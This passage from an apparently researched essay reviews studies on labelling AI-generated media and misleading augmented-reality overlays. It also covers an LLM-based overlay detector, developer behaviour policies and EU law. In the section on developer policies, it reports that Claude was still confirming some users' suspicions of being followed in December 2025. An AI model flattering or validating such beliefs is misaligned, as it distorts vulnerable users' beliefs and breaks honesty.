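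Several large experiments have tested labels that notify people about AI-generated content. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two survey experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with an image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as AI-generated and misleading. Some saw the post without a label, and others saw it with a label in a small banner under the image. After an unrelated, distracting task, participants rated how much they believed the post's claim.

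Every label lowered belief, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. These effects are about as large as the immediate effect of Xu and colleagues' one-sided search summaries. The wording made some difference. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations and "manipulated" by 0.27. In the second, a label saying that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people lowered it by 0.34.

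The plain "AI-generated" label had no detectable effect on whether people said they would share or like the post, although the other three labels in the first experiment reduced both. This isn't necessarily a failure, because a company that labels every AI picture, including harmless ones, may only want to tell people how the picture was made. But people seem to read more into the label. On average, participants said it helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the content was true, although the label gives no information about that.

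Labels can also affect how people judge posts without them. Wittenberg and colleagues warn that people may assume an unlabelled image has been verified. How much readers can infer from a missing label depends on the share of AI-generated images the platform labels. Suppose 20 of every 100 images in a feed are AI-generated and the platform labels 12 of them. Eight of the 88 unlabelled images are then AI-generated, or 9%, compared with 20% of the whole feed. Readers can reasonably trust an unlabelled image a little more than they would if nothing were labelled, but they would be wrong to assume it is genuine.

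### Who makes the correction

*No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation* (Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues, 2025) tested in the Netherlands whether it matters who corrects a false image. The 1,018 participants each saw a post with one of ten false images made for the study, such as the Frisian Islands under water or refugees camping in a public park. Most also saw a correction from an AI system, fact-checkers or other readers, which said that AI had made the photo and that the claim was misleading. Corrections by readers are called community notes, and X uses them widely.

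Overall, no correction had a statistically significant effect. On a seven-point scale, average agreement with the false claim was 3.07 without a correction, 2.84 with the AI label, 2.76 with the fact-check and 2.69 with the community note.

On average, these results are fairly similar to the American ones, though they appear to contradict them. If the groups were about equal in size, people who saw any correction scored 0.31 points lower than people who saw none, or about 0.16 standard deviations. The American labels lowered belief by 0.21 and 0.25. With only about 255 people in each group, the Dutch experiment could easily miss an effect of that size, so its main result is stronger evidence for a small effect than for no effect.

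There were real differences too. Weikmann and colleagues point out that some of their false claims were partly true, since forest fires do happen in the Netherlands, and this left less for a label to correct. Agreement with the claims was also low to begin with, so it had less room to fall.

How well corrections work may also depend on the topic. For the immigration images, agreement was 2.56 with a community note and 3.31 without a correction, a significant difference. The notes reduced the images' credibility most among people with strong anti-immigration attitudes. These people found the images more credible to start with, which left more room for a reduction, and they may also resent being corrected by an institution more than by other readers. None of the corrections clearly worked for climate change. Because the researchers made many comparisons, the immigration result needs to be replicated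 before anyone bases policy on it.

### True texts that lose credibility

Both experiments used only false images, so they can't show whether labels help people tell true from false. A label that made people distrust everything would have looked like a success. Lin and Zhang therefore tested true texts as well as false ones in *Visible sources and invisible risks*. They had GPT-4 write eight short posts about food and health in the style of the Chinese platform Weibo, four correct and four based on rumours experts had debunked. Then 433 people in China rated how credible each post was on a five-point scale. Each post appeared at random with or without a red warning that software had detected it as AI-generated.

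The warning made people rate the correct posts about 0.2 points less credible and the false ones more credible, which is the opposite of its purpose. The drop for correct posts was larger among people with more negative attitudes towards AI.

Lin and Zhang suggest that an AI label makes false claims that sound factual more credible because people think machines are objective, but makes correct claims less credible because people also think machines are cold and bad at explaining things. They add that people in China tend to be more optimistic about AI than people in Western countries, where earlier studies mostly found that AI labels made all labeled content less credible.

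A simpler explanation may be that the warning just made participants less sure of their own judgement. In a pretest, the researchers had kept only correct posts that people found credible and false posts that people found rather incredible. Uncertainty would therefore move ratings of both kinds towards the middle of the scale, making the correct posts seem less credible and the false ones more so. Researchers could test this with true claims that sound unlikely and false claims that sound plausible. If the warning raised ratings of the unlikely truths and lowered those of the plausible falsehoods, uncertainty would be the better explanation.

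The wording of the labels also helps explain why the three studies disagree. Every correction in the Dutch experiment called the claim misleading, and so did some of the American labels. The Chinese warning said only that AI had written the text, so readers had to guess what that implied about its truth. Lin and Zhang propose adding a second message saying that nobody has independently verified the information, but they didn't test it.

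This suggests that "AI-generated" would be a poor label for the visitor's glasses to put on a translated menu, because nearly everything they display comes from AI, including the many correct translations. With a label such as "small print unclear, ask the waiter", she would know which dish to ask about.

### Borders, buttons and outlines

Devices could also show people which objects are virtual. Palermos proposes giving these objects visible borders or a see-through effect. In *Policy and Practice Recommendations for Augmented and Mixed Reality* (University of Glasgow, March 2024), Colburn, Macpherson and colleagues similarly want devices to highlight virtual content by default. They would build this into the firmware, the basic software that runs the device, so that users could switch it off but app developers couldn't.

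Colburn and colleagues also want users to be able to find out who chose the overlays they see and what kind of profile of them the software used. This would help the visitor with the commission-driven glasses more than a border would, because she already knows that the labels are virtual. If she knew which company picked the labelled shops, she would at least have a reason to wonder how it makes money.

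Borders and labels of origin don't show what AI has removed from a person's view. People need a way to compare the edited view with the real one to notice what is missing. heise online's *Researchers warn of visual attacks in Augmented Reality* mentions the idea of a "reality button" that would immediately hide all overlays. On display glasses like Meta's, this would mean switching off the display. On a passthrough headset, the button would have to show the camera's unedited video, and if a single AI model generated the whole view, there would be no separate overlays to hide.

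The article also describes a demonstration that supports having such a button. Duke University researchers Yanming Xiu and Maria Gorlatova built a miniature city and had people steer a toy car through it while wearing a Meta Quest 3 headset. The headset changed the sign on a hospital to "Hotel" and added a false stop sign. In one trial, two of the three people went off course without noticing. Three people are too few to estimate how often this would happen, and steering a toy car is different from driving a real one. But people who don't notice a false sign have no reason to press the button, even if it works well.

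The glasses could automatically show the plain view from time to time. Suppose they did this for a moment once a minute, and each notice they hid would otherwise have been in the visitor's line of sight for ten seconds. Each hidden notice would then have a one-in-six chance of appearing, and after ten of them, the chance that at least one had appeared would be about 84%. She might still miss it, though, because experiments on change blindness suggest that people often miss even large changes.

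A faint outline around anything the glasses remove would be better because it stays in view and shows her where to look. It would also be more annoying, since someone who hides advertisements presumably doesn't want a street full of empty frames. An evening list of what was hidden that day, such as 41 advertisements and one handwritten notice on a bakery door, would be less intrusive, but she would learn about the notice too late to act on it.

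*Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026) proposes that AR systems always let people endorse, contest or override what the AI does. In one example, badges show a firefighter arriving at an incident which information the dispatcher confirmed and which AI inferred. The same badges on the visitor's "open" marks would show whether the baker had confirmed the hours that morning or software had guessed them.

None of these proposals includes a user trial. The *Ad-Blocked Reality* survey asked people what they thought of different ways to display a blocked advertisement, but not whether any of them helped people catch a mistake. Researchers could find out fairly easily by adding safeguards to the proposed experiment with hidden "closed" notices. They could give some participants a button, others outlines, and others nothing, and count how many closed shops each group believed were open.

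### Automatic detection

Software could also check for misleading overlays on the wearer's behalf. *Detecting Visual Information Manipulation Attacks in Augmented Reality* (Xiu and Gorlatova, 2025) presents a detector that compares the camera's image with what the wearer sees. Text-recognition software reads the words in both pictures, and the detector then sends the pictures and words to a language model (GPT-4o in most of the tests). The model describes the real scene and what the device has added, assesses whether the addition changes the scene's meaning, and answers yes or no to whether the overlay is misleading.

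To test the detector, Xiu and Gorlatova made 452 pairs of short videos, one with an overlay and one without. The overlay was misleading in 241 pairs and harmless in the other 211. One misleading overlay changed "Exit 3" to "Exit 8", and another changed an allergy warning from "traces of nuts" to "traces of milk". The detector classified 88.94% of the pairs correctly. It caught 215 of the misleading overlays (89.2%) and raised a false alarm for 24 of the harmless ones (11.4%).

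The balance between catches and false alarms depends partly on the instructions to the language model. The standard instructions described users as not easily fooled. When the researchers changed this to easily fooled, the detector caught 228 misleading overlays, 13 more than before, but flagged 125 of the 211 harmless ones.

### What 89% means when misleading overlays are rare

More than half of the overlays in the test were misleading. The share is presumably far smaller in ordinary use, which would make a warning less likely to be correct. Nobody has measured the real share, but if it is one in 1,000 and the detector performs as it did in the test, then ten of every 10,000 overlays would be misleading and the detector would catch about nine. It would also wrongly flag 11.4% of the 9,990 harmless ones, or about 1,140, so fewer than one warning in 100 would be correct.

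If the visitor saw 200 overlays a day, she would get about 23 false warnings daily and one correct warning every five or six days. She would probably stop reading the warnings within a week.

The share of warnings that are correct is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of overlays that are misleading, *d* is the share of misleading overlays that the detector catches, and *f* is the false alarm rate. The table keeps *d* at 89.2%. Of the false alarm rates, only 11.4% comes from the test, and the two lower ones are assumptions to show how much a better detector would help.

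| Share of overlays that are misleading | 11.4% false alarms (measured) | 1% false alarms (assumed) | 0.1% false alarms (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53%, as in the test | 90% of warnings correct | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 (assumed) | 7% | 47% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 (assumed) | 0.8% | 8% | 47% |

Lowering the false alarm rate would help the visitor much more than catching the remaining 11% of misleading overlays. If one overlay in 1,000 were misleading, fewer than one warning in 100 would be correct at the measured false alarm rate, even if the detector caught every misleading overlay.

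The false alarm rate in everyday use may be lower than 11.4%, because the researchers designed many of the harmless overlays to look like the misleading ones. One, for example, changed an allergy warning from "traces of nuts" to "nut ingredients". An ordinary arrow pointing to the station would be easier to classify. But someone who wanted to deceive people could test overlays on the detector until one got through.

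The detector is more useful when it doesn't flag an overlay than when it does. Under the same assumptions, it leaves about 8,855 of the 10,000 overlays unflagged, and only about one of those is misleading. The chance that an unflagged overlay is misleading is about 0.01%, compared with 0.1% for overlays in general. Instead of interrupting her with an alarm, a device could add a detail to flagged overlays, such as a small picture of the original sign, so that she would need only a glance to check a false alarm.

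The detector would miss some kinds of interference altogether. It checks for overlays that conflict with the scene, and the commission-driven glasses show none. Every label they put on a shop is true, and a pharmacy they leave unlabeled looks just as it would without glasses. The detector's check would also not be independent if it used the same language model that wrote the overlay.

The detector takes about seven seconds, in which time someone at a normal pace walks about ten metres. This is fast enough for reading a menu but too slow for crossing a road.

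The study's 26 participants watched the real and edited videos side by side and said whether the edited one was misleading. They mostly agreed with the researchers, which shows that the test set is sensible. But someone wearing an AR device sees only the edited view, and no participant received a warning from the detector while using AR and then decided what to believe. The 89% therefore measures the software's performance, not whether it helps the people it is supposed to protect.

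### What developers want their models to do

People would need to check less if the source were honest and showed its limits. Some AI developers publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, says Claude should offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views and foster independent thinking rather than reliance on Claude. Anthropic doesn't object to all reliance, since someone who wants a working program may not want to learn to code, but it considers it important whether people would, on reflection, endorse relying on Claude. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI likewise tells its models not to flatter users or steer them in pursuit of the models' own agenda.

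Endorsement on reflection is a better standard than satisfaction, since people gave higher ratings to conversations with Claude that had the potential to distort their beliefs. But someone who has learned to prefer subservience might also endorse it on reflection, so the standard works only for people whose reflection is reasonably free.

These documents state intentions, which models don't always follow. In December 2025, a month before Anthropic published the constitution, Claude was still confirming some users' suspicions that someone was following them. Researchers would have to measure how often this happens before and after a change in training to find out whether a policy has worked.

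The documents also cover only part of what a device does. A model in the visitor's glasses could honestly describe every shop it was asked about, while the maker of the glasses decided which shops to ask it about.

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) describe in more detail what would make an AI system a trustworthy source. They work at Google, which supplies the AI for its own glasses and Samsung's. They want a system to be demonstrably competent, which includes being able to tell established facts from inferences, opinions and guesses. It should keep its knowledge up to date, so that if it learns there is a new pope, it also updates what it says about the church's views. It should also be truthful, and honest about the limits of what it knows.

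They also ask for falsifiability, meaning that people can find out how the system reached a claim and what would prove it wrong. For the bakery, the answer might read, "Open until six according to the owner's website, but a notice on the door would override this." This would restore the visitor's ability to check the claim by telling her what to look for when she arrived, which a bare "open" doesn't do.

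Finally, Marchal and colleagues want AI to support people's reasoning rather than replace it. If someone shares notes for an essay, the system might ask what they think of the structure instead of offering to write the essay. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that this can conflict with what people want. Someone who asks for arguments that the Earth is flat may find added context pedantic, and someone in a hurry doesn't want to be asked questions. They propose that a system should refuse only in a few serious cases, such as incitement to violence, and should otherwise offer context by default and leave control to the user.

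This seems right for most questions, but it would be tiresome for all of them. A visitor who wants to know when the last boat leaves needs only the time and its source. Explanations may also backfire. Marchal and colleagues cite research in which people ignored complex explanations or trusted a system more just because it gave an explanation. Marchal and colleagues haven't tested their own proposals on users, and they point out that a gradual loss of skill could take years to show up.

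### New rights and existing laws

Companies can change voluntary policies at any time, so some researchers want legal protection. In *Augmenting People, Places & Media*, O'Hagan, Gugenheimer and colleagues (2023) propose new human rights for a world in which many people wear AR devices all day. They use "perceptual autonomy" to mean control over who can alter what you perceive. "Perceptual agency" concerns which things a person may alter, such as a stranger's appearance or a rival company's advertisement. They also discuss how to protect "perceptual integrity", the trust people place in what they perceive, without restricting free expression too much.

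A right of perceptual autonomy would give the visitor a complaint against the maker of the commission-driven glasses even if she had no false beliefs and found a good pharmacy. This right would therefore apply to a case that Sharma and colleagues' definition of disempowerment does not cover.

In a paper they call a provocation, O'Hagan and colleagues consider two reasons why new rights might be unnecessary. One is that existing rights may be enough if courts interpret them sensibly. They reply that the law is slow and tends to punish harm after it happens. For example, the law took a long time to deal with people using phone cameras to film up women's skirts. The other is that engineers could restrict what devices can do. But blocking all access to a camera also blocks its good uses, and engineers can't build in limits that society hasn't agreed on.

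Existing rights in Europe already offer some protection. *Why we turn to AI systems*, by the think tank CFG, cites the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects mental integrity and freedom of thought. CFG argues that influence is compatible with self-determination only if people can in principle be aware of it, evaluate it against their own goals and contest it. The secret commission meets none of these conditions. But the Charter rights bind EU institutions and governments rather than companies, so legislators have to turn them into specific rules. CFG also considers the rights untested against influence that builds up gradually.

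The EU's AI Act contains two such rules. One of them, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Sending the visitor to a pharmacy slightly further away probably doesn't cause significant harm, so the commission-driven glasses could well be legal. Hiding a hazard sign could easily be harmful enough, but if the software did it by mistake, it would be hard to call the technique manipulative.

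As adopted, the Act also requires companies, from 2 August 2026, to tell people when they are talking to an AI system and to mark AI-generated or manipulated images, sound and text in a way that other software can detect. The European Commission later proposed more time for systems already on the market. Because only software can read the mark, a tourist can't tell from the mark alone that her view of a street has been edited. The Act separately requires visible disclosure of deepfakes, but only from those who use the system professionally, which excludes a tourist editing her own view. That rule works much better for a fake photo in a news feed than for an edited street.

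### Rules that block what people want

Any of these rules could also stop people from doing something they have good reason to do. The visitor may want the advertisements removed with no sign that they were there. Someone who finds crowds overwhelming may be able to go to the market only if her headset blurs the people in it, and a reminder on every blurred face would defeat the purpose. Overriding these choices for people's own good would be paternalistic, which is an odd way to protect autonomy.

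Colburn and colleagues accept that people may want seamless AR for art, leisure or training, and that banning it would itself undermine autonomy. They argue that the protection should be on by default and that users, but not developers, may switch it off. The visitor can then have her clean street, and she knows it is edited because she chose to edit it.

This is a good reply to the charge of paternalism, but it leaves two practical problems. The first is that Meta writes the firmware for its own glasses, so putting the protection there stops other companies from removing it but not Meta. Stopping the maker itself would take a legal rule. The second is that every time the visitor put on the glasses, the maker could ask her to turn off the borders, until she agreed. By Carter's argument about consent, her agreement would then count for little. It would help if she had to switch off the protection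 for one purpose at a time, such as hiding advertisements, and if the setting expired after a while. She might also want hazard signs to stay visible whatever she had hidden. That restricts her choices very little, because she only asked to hide advertisements.

A rule isn't paternalistic when it protects someone other than the person it restricts. The man labeled "Unemployed" never agreed to the label and couldn't see it, and a ban on false labels would protect him from other people's devices. O'Hagan and colleagues ask whether AR users should need a person's consent before altering how that person looks, and Colburn and colleagues want governments to review whether defamation law covers false overlays.

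These protections can conflict with a wearer's control over what she sees. O'Hagan and colleagues describe a sports fan who adds a virtual rainbow to his clothes to show support for LGBTQ+ people, but other people's glasses hide it. They suggest that this might infringe his right to express himself, and that some overlays should perhaps be impossible to hide. That seems to go too far for individuals, since a spectator who filters out the rainbow is doing much the same as looking away. But if a government hid the rainbow on every pair of glasses in the stadium, no wearer could choose to see it. A law could forbid governments from doing this and still let individuals set their own filters.
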